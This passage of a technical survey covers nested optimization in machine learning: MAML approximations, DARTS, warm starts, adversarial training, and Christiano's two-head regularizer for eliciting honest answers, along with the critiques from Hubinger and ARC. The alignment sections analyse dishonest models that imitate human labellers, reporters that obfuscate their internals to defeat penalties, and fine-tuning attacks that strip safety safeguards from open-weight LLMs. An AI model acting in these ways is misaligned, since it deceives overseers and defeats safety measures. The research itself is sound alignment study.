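A larger $\lambda$ gives a better approximation but makes training harder. The trainer has to keep two inner players near their optima, and $\lambda$ multiplies their tracking errors. With $\lambda = 10$, an error of 0.05 in $z$ changes the outer gradient by 0.5, which is larger than the slope at $x = 0.6$. The curvature in $y$ also rises from 1 to 11, so $y$ needs smaller steps.

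### When first-order shortcuts work

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which looks for initial weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. With one inner step, the adapted weights for task $i$ are $y_i = x - \eta\nabla\ell_i^{\text{train}}(x)$, and the outer player minimizes the average of $\ell_i^{\text{test}}(y_i)$. Each task contributes

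$$\left(I - \eta\nabla^2\ell_i^{\text{train}}(x)\right)\nabla\ell_i^{\text{test}}(y_i)$$

to the outer gradient. First-order MAML replaces the matrix in parentheses with the identity. It ignores second derivatives, but it does not drop the response term, which would leave no gradient at all. It assumes that the adapted weights move exactly as far as the initial ones.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, moves the initial weights part of the way toward the trained weights, and repeats with another task.

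These shortcuts can lead to different answers. Suppose a model with a single weight $y$ has two tasks, and each task's training and test losses are the same. Task A has loss $\tfrac12 y^2$ and task B has loss $\tfrac52(y-1)^2$. Five inner steps of size 0.1 remove 41% of the distance to A's optimum and 97% of the distance to B's. The model can learn B from almost anywhere, so the best starting point is close to A's optimum at 0.

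| Method | Starting point it reaches | Loss after adaptation, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.01 | 1 |
| First-order MAML | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Reptile | 0.70 | 36 |
| Minimizing the average loss before adaptation | 0.83 | 50 |

More outer training does not remove these errors. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls the bias of first-order MAML irreducible and says that Reptile's is unclear in general. In some settings, though, the bias has little or no effect on the solution. If both tasks had the same curvature, every method in the table would reach 0.5. With inner steps a hundred times smaller, MAML and first-order MAML nearly agree, at 0.828 and 0.831, but the inner loop hardly adapts the model. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) derives conditions under which ignoring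 the second-order term does not affect convergence.

The shortcuts often did well on real images. In the standard tests, a model must tell apart several new classes after seeing one example of each. These tests use photographs from Mini-ImageNet and handwritten characters from Omniglot.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes | Omniglot, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.7% | 95.8% |
| First-order MAML | 48.1% | 89.4% |
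| Reptile | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Implicit MAML, gradient descent inside | 49.0% | 94.5% |
| Implicit MAML, second-order method inside | 49.3% | 96.2% |

The differences on Mini-ImageNet are within the margins of error, about 1.8 points for most methods. On Omniglot, both shortcuts score more than six points below MAML, and implicit differentiation closes most or all of that gap. With only five Omniglot classes, first-order MAML was within half a point of MAML, so an easy test can fail to show how much accuracy the approximation loses on harder ones.

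Finn and colleagues suggest that first-order MAML works because ReLU networks are almost linear over short distances, which makes their second derivatives small. Omitting these derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster. Nichol and colleagues give another reason. For small inner steps, the expected outer gradient of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile has one part that lowers the average loss before adaptation and another that aligns gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch also helps on the others. Relative to the loss-lowering part, the alignment part has half as much weight in first-order MAML as in MAML, and a quarter as much in Reptile. First-order MAML and Reptile get this second-order effect without computing second derivatives because they use gradients taken after the weights have moved.

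First-order MAML also needs fresh data for its outer gradient. When Nichol and colleagues drew every batch from the same small training set, its accuracy dropped once the final batch began to repeat earlier examples, a problem Reptile did not have.

The identity approximation makes sense only when the outer parameters are a starting point for the inner ones. *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019) trains a stereo-vision network to adapt to new scenes, and recommends the first-order version to save computation. A second network in the same system estimates confidence and weights the adaptation. Its only gradient comes through the adaptation step, so the first-order version cannot train it. Nor can the first-order version train a penalty strength, or any other setting that affects the outer loss only by changing how the inner player learns.

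### Objectives that look only a few steps ahead

Even an exact outer gradient gives bad results if the outer objective covers too little of the inner player's training. Training a large network takes many thousands of steps, so methods that tune the learning rate by gradient descent usually unroll only a short stretch of training and minimize the loss at its end.

A method that chooses the learning rate by looking only five steps ahead can cut it too early. Suppose a model's loss has a steep direction with curvature 1 and noisy gradients, and a flat direction with curvature 0.01 and no noise. The learning rate is 1, and each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss. Cutting the rate to 0.1 averages out the noise, so the total loss falls to 0.69 within five steps, compared with 0.95 at a rate of 1. But the lower rate also slows progress in the flat direction. The loss is 0.35 after 220 steps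 at 0.1, compared with 0.04 after 200 steps at 1 followed by 20 at 0.1.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 dimensions, comparing three ways to choose the learning rate and momentum for a run of 250 steps. Minimizing the loss one step ahead gave a final loss of 63.86, the best constant settings gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the final loss gave 4.25. Without noise, minimizing the loss one step ahead did as well as optimizing the whole schedule.

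They then trained a small network on handwritten digits and fitted the initial learning rate and decay exponent to horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The decay exponents for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. After 20,000 steps, training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the schedule fitted to 100 steps than with the one fitted to 20,000, although the gap in classification error was smaller.

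Adjusting the learning rate during training failed in the same way. With a horizon of five steps, the learning rate quickly fell to very small values on both digits and small photographs, from widely different starting points. Wu and colleagues tried removing the noise by using the same batch for all five steps, but the learning rates then became so large that training was unstable.

The short objective is the most likely cause, because their outer gradients were unbiased and they used far more computation on the outer problem than would be practical. They exempt few-shot learning from the criticism because its inner loop is just as short when the model is in use. The exemption would not cover a model trained against an attacker that takes only a few steps, because an opponent who attacks the deployed model can take as many steps as their computing resources allow.

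### Architecture search that got worse as its loss improved

Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, chooses the operations inside a neural network by gradient descent. At each connection, it computes a weighted mixture of candidate operations. The mixture weights are the outer parameters, trained to minimize the validation loss, and the ordinary network weights are the inner parameters, trained to minimize the training loss. DARTS alternates between updating the two and approximates the inner optimum with a single gradient step. In the one-parameter example at the start of this section, a single step of size 0.1 would recover 10% of the response. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights, discards the rest, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

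*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS on 12 benchmarks, pairing four restricted sets of operations with three image datasets. Three of the sets were subsets of the original one, so they should have been easier to search. The fourth contained only a useful convolution and random noise. On CIFAR-10, DARTS selected noise for five of the eight operations in the network's main building block. A random search with shared weights beat DARTS on nine of the 12 benchmarks.

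Zela and colleagues also built a search space of only 81 architectures and evaluated them all beforehand. DARTS got close to the best one, but after about 40 passes through the data it selected worse architectures, while the search network's validation error kept converging.

They considered whether the approximate nested optimization was to blame, but rejected this because validation error converged in every case. They blame overfitting to the validation set and high curvature of the validation loss in the mixture weights. At a sharp minimum, discarding operations can raise the loss a great deal. Across 24 architectures in one search space, the correlation between the largest curvature and the final test error was 0.87. When they stopped the search in response to a rapid rise in curvature, the average test error fell on all 12 benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, in the space with the noise operation,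 it fell from 6.95% to 4.17%.

Stronger regularization of the inner player also helped. In the noise space, randomly dropping up to 60% of the paths through the network lowered the search network's validation accuracy from about 86.5% to 74.6%, but raised the accuracy of the architectures it found, after retraining, from 93.1% to 96.5%.

The converging validation error is weak evidence that DARTS solved the nested problem, because it is measured with the network weights that developed alongside the mixture weights, not with the weights that fresh training would produce. The final test uses fresh training, but it also discards operations and enlarges the network, so it cannot separate the effects of these changes. Zela and colleagues measured the effect of discarding operations alone, with the network weights fixed, and found that accuracy never dropped much when curvature was low.

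### Inner problems with many optima

Fresh training can produce different weights because a large network usually has many sets of weights that fit its training data equally well. The outer loss may differ among them. A model with two weights and one training example is enough to show this. Let the outer parameters $x = (x_1, x_2)$ be the example's features, let its label be 1, and let

$$g = \tfrac12(x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 - 1)^2, \qquad f = \tfrac12(y_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12(y_2-1)^2.$$

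At $x = (0,1)$, every $y$ with $y_2 = 1$ has zero inner loss. Vicol and colleagues distinguish four ways to choose among such optima.

| Solution | Inner optimum it selects | $y$ at $x = (0,1)$ | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The one with the lowest outer loss | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Pessimistic | The one with the highest outer loss | None, since $y_1$ has no limit | Unlimited |
| Cold start | The one that training reaches from a fixed initial state, here (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
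| Warm start | The one that training reaches from its previous state | (1, 1) if $x$ was (1, 0) before | 0 |

The warm start does well because of an earlier example. While $x$ was $(1,0)$, training moved the weights from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. When $x$ changed to $(0,1)$, the prediction no longer depended on $y_1$, so training raised $y_2$ to 1 and left $y_1$ at 1.

A single example can also train both weights. With $x = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, gradient descent from $(0,0)$ reaches $(1,1)$. An outer player that tests each $x$ from a cold start can find this example. The warm-started run gets no gradient toward it, because its outer loss is already zero at $x = (0,1)$.

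If the inner problem is strongly convex, it has only one optimum, so all four solutions are the same. Vicol and colleagues prove that warm and cold starts are then equivalent if the inner player trains to convergence in every round. A warm-started player that takes only a few steps per round can still lag behind the optimum, but any equilibrium it reaches is also an equilibrium for full training.

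Multiple optima also cause trouble for implicit differentiation, because the curvature matrix has no inverse and the equation for the response therefore has many solutions. Vicol and colleagues use the smallest solution as the reference. They also studied an outer problem with many solutions, in which 13 artificial data points are adjusted so that a curve fits one original point. Crude and accurate approximations of the response all fitted the point, but the crude ones led to larger outer parameters.

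### Information left in the inner model

Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few artificial examples. The examples are the outer parameters, and the inner player trains a model on them. The outer loss is that model's loss on the original data. The model never trains on the original data directly, so one would expect it to learn only from the current artificial examples.

Vicol and colleagues got a different result when they trained two artificial points and a warm-started network together on two classes arranged as concentric rings. Over thousands of updates, the points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network fitted their whole path. It did nearly as well on the original data as a network trained on that data. But new networks trained on only the two points, taken from the end of training or any earlier stage, did poorly.

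The same happened with MNIST images of handwritten digits, where the outer parameters were one artificial image and a label that could mix all ten digits. During warm-started training the label kept changing, so the model learned different digits at different times. The table gives accuracy on the original data, where guessing gets about 10%. The last row comes from a related task in which the outer parameters transform the training images.

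| Task | Warm start | Cold start | New model trained on the final warm-start parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 artificial image | 90.8% | 30.7% | 12.9% |
| MNIST, 10 artificial images | 97.5% | 89.1% | 17.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 artificial image | 88.2% | 33.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 artificial image | 50.3% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| MNIST, learned image transformation | 92.8% | 84.9% | 9.2% |

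If developers keep the inner model after training, the warm-start result may be a real gain. Vicol and colleagues suspect that such gains partly explain why hyperparameters that change during training sometimes beat any fixed setting, though they warn that the inner model can overfit the validation data. In an alignment scheme, developers instead keep the outer player, whose score against a warm-started inner player may depend on a training history that other critics or attackers don't share.

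A zero inner loss therefore shows that $y$ is one of the inner optima for the current $x$, but not that training has solved the nested problem or would reach $y$ again. In the two-weight example, both losses are zero at $x = (0,1)$ and $y = (1,1)$, yet a fresh model trained on the same $x$ has an outer loss of 0.5. The direct test is to freeze the outer parameters, retrain the inner player from several new starting points, and compare the outer losses. Restarting a verifier each round applies the same idea during training.

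Penalty methods do not remove this problem. They minimize over $x$ and $y$ together, so among equally good inner optima they select the one best for the outer player. In the two-weight example they accept the optimistic solution, $x = (0,1)$ with $y = (1,1)$. This is the wrong solution for a claim about attackers, because attackers have no reason to pick the response most favourable to the model. If the inner loss is not convex, $z$ can also get stuck at a poor local minimum. The bracket in the penalty can then be zero or negative even though $y$ is far from optimal.

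### Why no general method is fast

Nesting can make even linear problems hard. Let each outer parameter $x_i$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the inner player make each $y_i$ as large as it can without exceeding $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$. The best response is the smaller of these two numbers, which is zero only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. An outer loss that heavily penalizes $y_i$ therefore forces each $x_i$ to be 0 or 1. With linear constraints on the $x_i$, the nested problem can represent any linear optimization problem over 0-1 variables, a class that includes many NP-hard problems. The inner problem has a unique solution that is easy to compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from the nesting.

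If the inner problem is not convex, even checking that a solution is optimal can be hard. Suppose the inner player has to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a given division is the best. Like the earlier hardness results, these results concern worst cases.

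## Regularizers that contain an optimization problem

Most regularizers, such as the sum of the squared weights, take little compute. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed one whose value depends on a second optimization problem, and he hoped that alternating gradient steps would make it practical to compute.

Suppose a model is trained on human answers to questions about what will happen next in a video, such as whether Alice will take the train home. A model with a good internal picture of the world can fit these answers in two ways. The intended model translates its picture into words, while the instrumental model predicts what the human labellers would say. If someone secretly blackmails Alice, the intended model reports it, but the instrumental model doesn't, because the labellers would not have noticed.

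Christiano worried that training would favour the instrumental model because that model is simpler. A world model that predicts people well must already represent how they use language, so the instrumental model only has to look up what they would say, while the intended model needs its own rules for connecting words to the world.

### Two heads and a two-stage prior

His proposal gives one network two output heads, an intended one and an instrumental one, on top of a shared world model. It also changes the prior, which determines the parameters that training favours before using any data. The first stage of the prior sets both heads and part of the world model, excluding how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest at random, repeating until the two heads agree on a set of training questions.

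A simplicity prior favors models that take fewer bits to describe. In Christiano's example, the world model takes a trillion bits, the intended head 10,000 and the instrumental head 1,000, so the prior normally favors the instrumental model by 9,000 bits. The two-headed model needs 11,000 bits for its heads. But if only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible human models uses language as the intended head does, the agreement condition rules out all the others, and the second stage needs 10,000 fewer bits. The total is then a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model alone.

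To break the tie, Christiano suggested two labelling processes. The simple one is to ask a person what happened. The complex one also uses cameras, other witnesses and help from AI systems, and it catches some of that person's mistakes. The heads have to agree only where the simple labels are right, but the first head must also fit the corrected examples. If predicting the complex labels takes 2,000 bits, the honest solution has a 1,000-bit advantage. For this to work, the labels must contain no errors that the model could recognize, because each one favours the instrumental model. Christiano called the assumptions behind this comparison heroic.

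For a neural network, he replaced bits with squared distances between parameters. Training starts at $\theta_0$, the first stage chooses $\theta_1$, and the second stage chooses the final parameters $\theta_2$. Let $C(\theta)$ be the average disagreement between the heads, $\lambda$ a large constant, and $L(\theta)$ the log probability that the first head gives to the training answers. Up to a constant, the quantity to maximize is

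$$L(\theta_2) - \|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2 - \|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2) - \log Z(\theta_1),$$

$$Z(\theta_1) = \int e^{-\|z-\theta_1\|^2-\lambda C(z)}\,dz.$$

The integral $Z$ adds up all the ways the second stage could have made the heads agree. If few of them are near $\theta_1$, then $Z$ is small and $-\log Z$ is a large reward, which offsets the penalty on the intended head.

The gradient with respect to $\theta_1$ is

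$$2\big(\theta_2 - \mathbb{E}[z]\big) - 2(\theta_1-\theta_0),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the average of $z$ under the distribution inside the integral. Training therefore pushes $\theta_1$ toward the parameters that fit the data and away from those that merely make the heads agree. But this average depends on $\theta_1$, so computing it exactly takes a new search after every outer step.

Christiano was hopeful because the best $z$ should change slowly as $\theta_1$ changes, so the trainer could update an existing $z$ with a few gradient steps, much as GAN training updates the discriminator. He also sketched a version that needs less compute, which trains $\theta_2$ as usual and adjusts $\theta_1$ so that each $\theta_2$ training step reduces the disagreement as much as possible.

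### Testing the slow-change argument

To see how fast the inner optimum moves, replace the average with the single best $z$, which minimizes $\|z-\theta_1\|^2+\lambda C(z)$. The formula for the response in the first section gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta_1} = 2\left[2I+\lambda\nabla^2 C(z^*)\right]^{-1}.$$

If $C$ is convex, the best $z$ never moves further than $\theta_1$ does, so Christiano's premise is correct. The inner player can still lag, because a large $\lambda$ forces it to take small steps. If $\lambda$ times the largest curvature of $C$ is 2,000, a safe step removes only about 0.1% of the error in directions where $C$ is flat, so by the tracking bound's reasoning, $z$ trails by about 1,000 outer steps there.

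A neural network's disagreement is unlikely to be convex everywhere. Where $C$ curves downward strongly enough to cancel the distance term, the response grows without limit and the best $z$ can jump.

When the inner problem has multiple optima, the inner player can settle at the wrong one even if the outer player moves slowly. For example, suppose a model has one parameter that starts at $\theta_0=0$. The data require $\theta_2=3$, and the heads agree only in equally narrow regions around $-1$ and 3. The exact objective is highest at $\theta_1\approx1.12$. An inner player that starts near 0 settles at $-1$, the closer region, and stays there because the heads disagree over a wide region between $-1$ and 3. The outer gradient becomes $8-2\theta_1$, which leads to $\theta_1=4$.

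| $\theta_1$ | Reported score with $z$ stuck at $-1$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 8 | −16 |

The outer player has received a reward for moving away from $-1$, although agreement at 3 has become easy. Smaller steps produce the same result. Letting the inner player also consider the trained parameters, $\theta_2$, would detect the error here, but it would still miss other regions that neither set of parameters has visited.

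Because $-\log Z$ is a reward, failing to find agreeing parameters inflates the outer player's score. When the inner player lags, the regularizer rewards conditions that are hard for gradient descent to satisfy, whether or not they are rare. Suppose the heads agree whenever a long string of bits contains an even number of ones. Half of all strings satisfy this condition, so it should earn one bit. But the gradient doesn't indicate which bit to flip, so an inner player that starts with an odd number of ones could report that no agreeing parameters exist.

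We also can't tell from a single $z$ how many similar solutions surround it. If each of 1,000 parameters has twice as much room in one region as in another, the first region has $2^{1000}$ times the volume. This is a difference of 1,000 bits, which equals the honest solution's whole margin in Christiano's example. A GAN's inner problem is easier in this respect because the generator needs only the best discriminator, not an integral over all of them.

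Christiano recognized that most of the difficulty came from integrating over the whole space. He argued that a local measure might be enough, because what matters is how well $\theta_1$ explains the steps that gradient descent actually takes. But a local measure would be a different regularizer, and the counting argument for the honest model does not automatically apply to it.

Christiano also wanted to treat the intended head as fixed when differentiating $C$. Otherwise training could make the heads agree by simplifying the model's picture of the world until every question had a simple answer. Suppose the intended head outputs $w$, the instrumental head outputs $v$, and $C=\tfrac12(v-w)^2$. The full gradient moves $v$ and $w$ toward each other, so training partly changes the model's picture of the world to match what people would say. With the intended head fixed, only $v$ moves.

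But this modified update is not the gradient of any function of $v$ and $w$, so theorems about gradient descent on a single objective no longer apply. The modification can also fail when the heads share parameters. If they output $w$ and $2w$, the modified update still shrinks $w$ to zero, where both heads give the same empty answer. Christiano said he felt very uneasy about this part. He thought the change made the algorithm much more likely to work but harder to analyse.

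### Hubinger's attacks on the exact version

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger (2021) analysed the proposal, which he had worked on with Christiano. In his analysis, a defender proposes a prior and an honest model, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that takes fewer bits to describe. The analysis assumes exact sampling from the prior, so a lagging inner player causes none of the failures below.

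The first weakness is that the model doesn't have to use the agreement condition to compare honest answers with human ones. The first stage can impose any test on the second to reduce the number of bits needed to specify it. A dishonest model could test whether its world model predicts one part of each training input from the rest. This test saves many bits because it is very demanding, and the model can still answer by mimicking people. An honest model could add the same test, but if the test already determines much of how people use language, the intended head no longer saves as many bits as it takes to specify. Hubinger considered this probably the most fatal problem for the original version.

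One possible repair is to check the condition on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. This would require a second inner player, a GAN-like adversary that searches for inputs that break the condition. The adversary must also never see the training data. If it did, it could present digitally signed documents copied from that data, which it could not have forged, and a test limited to signed documents would again reward the model for fitting the dataset.

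People are often mistaken on arbitrary inputs, so the condition should apply only where a person ought to understand the question. But if the second stage fills in a human who understands nothing, the condition never applies and every model passes. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the repaired version. Applying the condition only to basic facts might avoid the problem, if someone can specify those facts without using the human model.

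A related attack changes the human model so that complicated events never happen. For instance, if people in the model never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to describe what they would do at that age. Treating the intended head as fixed should help. Hubinger turned that idea into an exact sampling procedure and found that it roughly halved the attack's advantage, which might not be enough. One step of the procedure samples uniformly from all models, which is probably impossible with neural networks.

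The squared distances also cause a problem, because moving a parameter by $d$ in one stage adds $d^2$ to the penalty, while moving it halfway in each stage adds only $d^2/2$ in total. This reduction applies to every parameter, including those unrelated to agreement. Christiano acknowledged the effect and said he didn't particularly believe that this formulation would work. He had presented the proposal as work in progress and expected few of its details to survive. Hubinger suggested architectures in which the penalty on a model grows linearly with its size, which would remove the reduction.

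### What became of the proposal

Within months, Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had changed its view of the problem. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) separates the predictor, which models the world, from the reporter, which answers questions about it. The two-head proposal aimed to remove the advantage a reporter gets from reusing the predictor's model of people. But a reporter can also build its own model of people, and doing so may still be simpler than translating honestly. ARC therefore focused on this more general case.

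The report considers a similar regularizer, which penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter should work with few, because it depends on the details of how its predictor represents the world. Let $G(\theta)$ be the size of a predictor's squared weights plus its inconsistency with the reporter. For the real predictor $\theta$, the penalty includes

$$G(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} G(\theta').$$

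The pseudocode in *Eliciting latent knowledge* solves the inner problem again at every step, but for practical use the report proposes training $\theta'$ alongside the real predictor and reusing it from step to step. This relies on the same assumption of slow change. If $\theta'$ lags, the penalty is too small, and a reporter is rated as specific because the search has not yet found the alternative.

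This regularizer fails even with a perfect search. A dishonest reporter can memorize what its predictor should look like and output nonsense when paired with any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score. Memorizing is easy if the predictor is large but simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms that obey a few laws.

Two entrants in a 2022 contest proposed also penalizing reporters that are easy to modify to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that a dishonest reporter could have obfuscated internals, which would make modifying it as hard as learning to simulate people from scratch.

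ARC's 2021 report still lists a generalization of the two-head method among its more promising approaches. In this version, the learned part specifies a family of possible reporters and consistency selects one. If someone had to deploy a powerful system soon, ARC also recommends trying the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, combined with penalties on complexity and computing time. That advice assumes a varied group of reporters and treats a warning from any of them as a reason to stop.

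### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the first GAN

GANs had already come up in a 2018 exchange about Christiano's wider plans for alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that complicated training schemes would work without long periods of trouble. If they did, he wrote, GANs would have worked on the first try and become stable within six months.

Christiano replied that, by Goodfellow's account, the first GAN worked the night Goodfellow thought of it. He added that GANs were unstable in the ways one would expect on paper, and that he would be content if alignment went as GANs had. He would accept a lot of tinkering if researchers could do it in advance and the effort did not grow with the size of the AI project. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment was this kind of problem, and believed Yudkowsky was over 90%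 confident that it was not.

Both men had a point, since the first GAN produced images quickly but researchers then spent years on mode collapse, cycling and vanishing gradients. Their exchange took place three years before the two-head proposal, so neither was judging that regularizer.

A GAN worked if it produced good images, and the experiments with frozen generators showed that it could do so with a discriminator far from its best response. Christiano's regularizer has to measure the rarity of agreement accurately enough to distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one, so a useful direction from the inner player is not enough. The success of GANs is therefore poor evidence for the slow-change argument that alternating updates would solve his inner problem.

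Tinkering would also be harder than it was with GANs, where researchers could look at the generated images or measure how much of the data the images covered. The honest and dishonest models give the same answers on the training questions, so a developer could not tell from those answers whether the regularizer had worked. Experiments would need questions whose answers the researchers knew but the simulated labellers got wrong.

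### Safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, implemented a training objective with an optimization inside it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to undo its safety training. Their method simulates such attacks during training and looks for weights $\theta$ from which the attacks fail:

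$$\min_\theta\; a\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell_{\text{tamper}}(A(\theta))\big] + b\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, $\ell_{\text{tamper}}$ is low if the safeguard survives, and $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The constants $a$ and $b$ balance the two losses. For dangerous knowledge, the safeguard counts as surviving if the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text remain highly uncertain.

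The inner player simulates an attack of up to 64 fine-tuning steps. Each attack starts from the current weights, so it can't be out of date, as Christiano's $z$ could. However, 64 steps may be too few to show what a longer attack would do.

To save memory, Tamirisa and colleagues computed the outer gradient with the same shortcut as first-order MAML. The envelope theorem does not justify the shortcut, because the attacker lowers its own loss on hazardous text while the defender maximizes uncertainty, and these goals are not exact opposites.

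In the original tests, the safeguards withstood many attacks of hundreds of steps or more, much longer than those used in training. Later evaluations found the safeguards considerably less robust than those tests suggested.

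## Adversarial training with an imperfect attacker

Adversarial training of image classifiers usually restarts the attacker for every batch, so the attacker cannot fall behind over thousands of rounds as a GAN discriminator can. The main risk is that its short search on each image misses the alteration that would most increase the classifier's loss. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues still call the method the most effective way to make deep networks robust.

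### The objective and its inner loop

Let $x$ be the classifier's weights, $u$ an image, $c$ its correct label and $\delta$ the attacker's change to the pixels. Mądry and colleagues minimize

$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le r}\; \ell(x, u+\delta, c)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the most that any pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, they set $r$ to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The inner loop uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to increase the loss. It starts from a random change within the allowed range. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the range. After seven steps, one ordinary training step updates the classifier on the altered images. A batch therefore needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

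The maximum is inside the average, so each image has its own inner problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that ordinary alternating updates don't fit this structure, because knowing the best change for one image helps little in finding the best change for the next.

To test how good the local search is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different changes to the image, about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, but their final losses were nearly equal and had no outliers. This is good evidence that more gradient steps would not find a much worse change, though it can't rule out an isolated one. More searching did lower their classifier's accuracy somewhat on handwritten digits, from 93.2% against 40 steps from one start to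 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the inner loop with a single step of size $r$ from the clean image. If the loss is linear over the allowed range, this step finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues compared classifiers trained in three ways on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
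|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Against one step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The classifier in the middle row is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack it trained against had stopped working.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that this failure happens suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. In one case recorded by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the one-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD for about 22 passes through the data, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher. Then, within a single pass, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy against the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who monitored only this training attack would have seen a large improvement.

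The classifier had become strongly curved around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in the allowed range around it. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. The one-step attack relies on the gradient at the clean image, which no longer matched the gradient elsewhere in the range.

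A loss with one pixel and $r = 1$ shows how this can happen:

$$\ell(\delta) = 0.1\,\delta + \sin^2(\pi\delta).$$

The slope at 0 is positive, so the one-step attack moves to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 0.1. Small steps stop near $\delta = 0.5$, where the loss is about 1.05. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern in collapsed classifiers, where PGD's changes tended to lie in the interior of the range, whereas against robust classifiers they lay near its edge.

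The earlier tracking bounds assumed that the smoothness constant $L$ stays fixed during training, but here the outer player lowers its training loss by changing the curvature of the inner problem. Ostrovskii and colleagues prove that a linear approximation of the attacker's problem is safe if the diameter of the allowed range is at most on the order of the target accuracy. A quadratic approximation allows a larger range. For a target accuracy of 0.001, ignoring constants, the diameter can be 0.001 with the linear approximation and 0.01 with the quadratic one. But the constants depend on the curvature, so a range that is safe at the start of training may be too large later.

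### Remedies and disputed explanations

Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point often prevents the collapse. They tested each classifier on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attack that took 50 steps from each of ten starts.

| Attack during training | Clean images | Strong attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
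| One step of 8 from the previous batch's change | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Their conclusion that a rough solution of the inner problem is enough for training was too optimistic. Seven steps still gave the best result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step training from a random start collapses to 0% once $r$ reaches 10. Two-step training also collapsed, at a larger $r$.

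Researchers also disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought the classifier has to see changes from the whole range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change from ten-step PGD to the corners of the range, and robustness stayed almost the same (50.6% against 50.5%). They argue that a random start helps only because it shortens the average change, which improves the linear approximation. In support of this, a one-step attack of size 7 with no randomness did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%) when both runs stopped early.

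A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the successful runs succeed because they can recover from a collapse. As evidence, it reports a run without random starts that stayed usable because training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began.

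Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on curvature:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_u \ell(x,u,c),\; \nabla_u \ell(x,u+\eta,c)\big),$$

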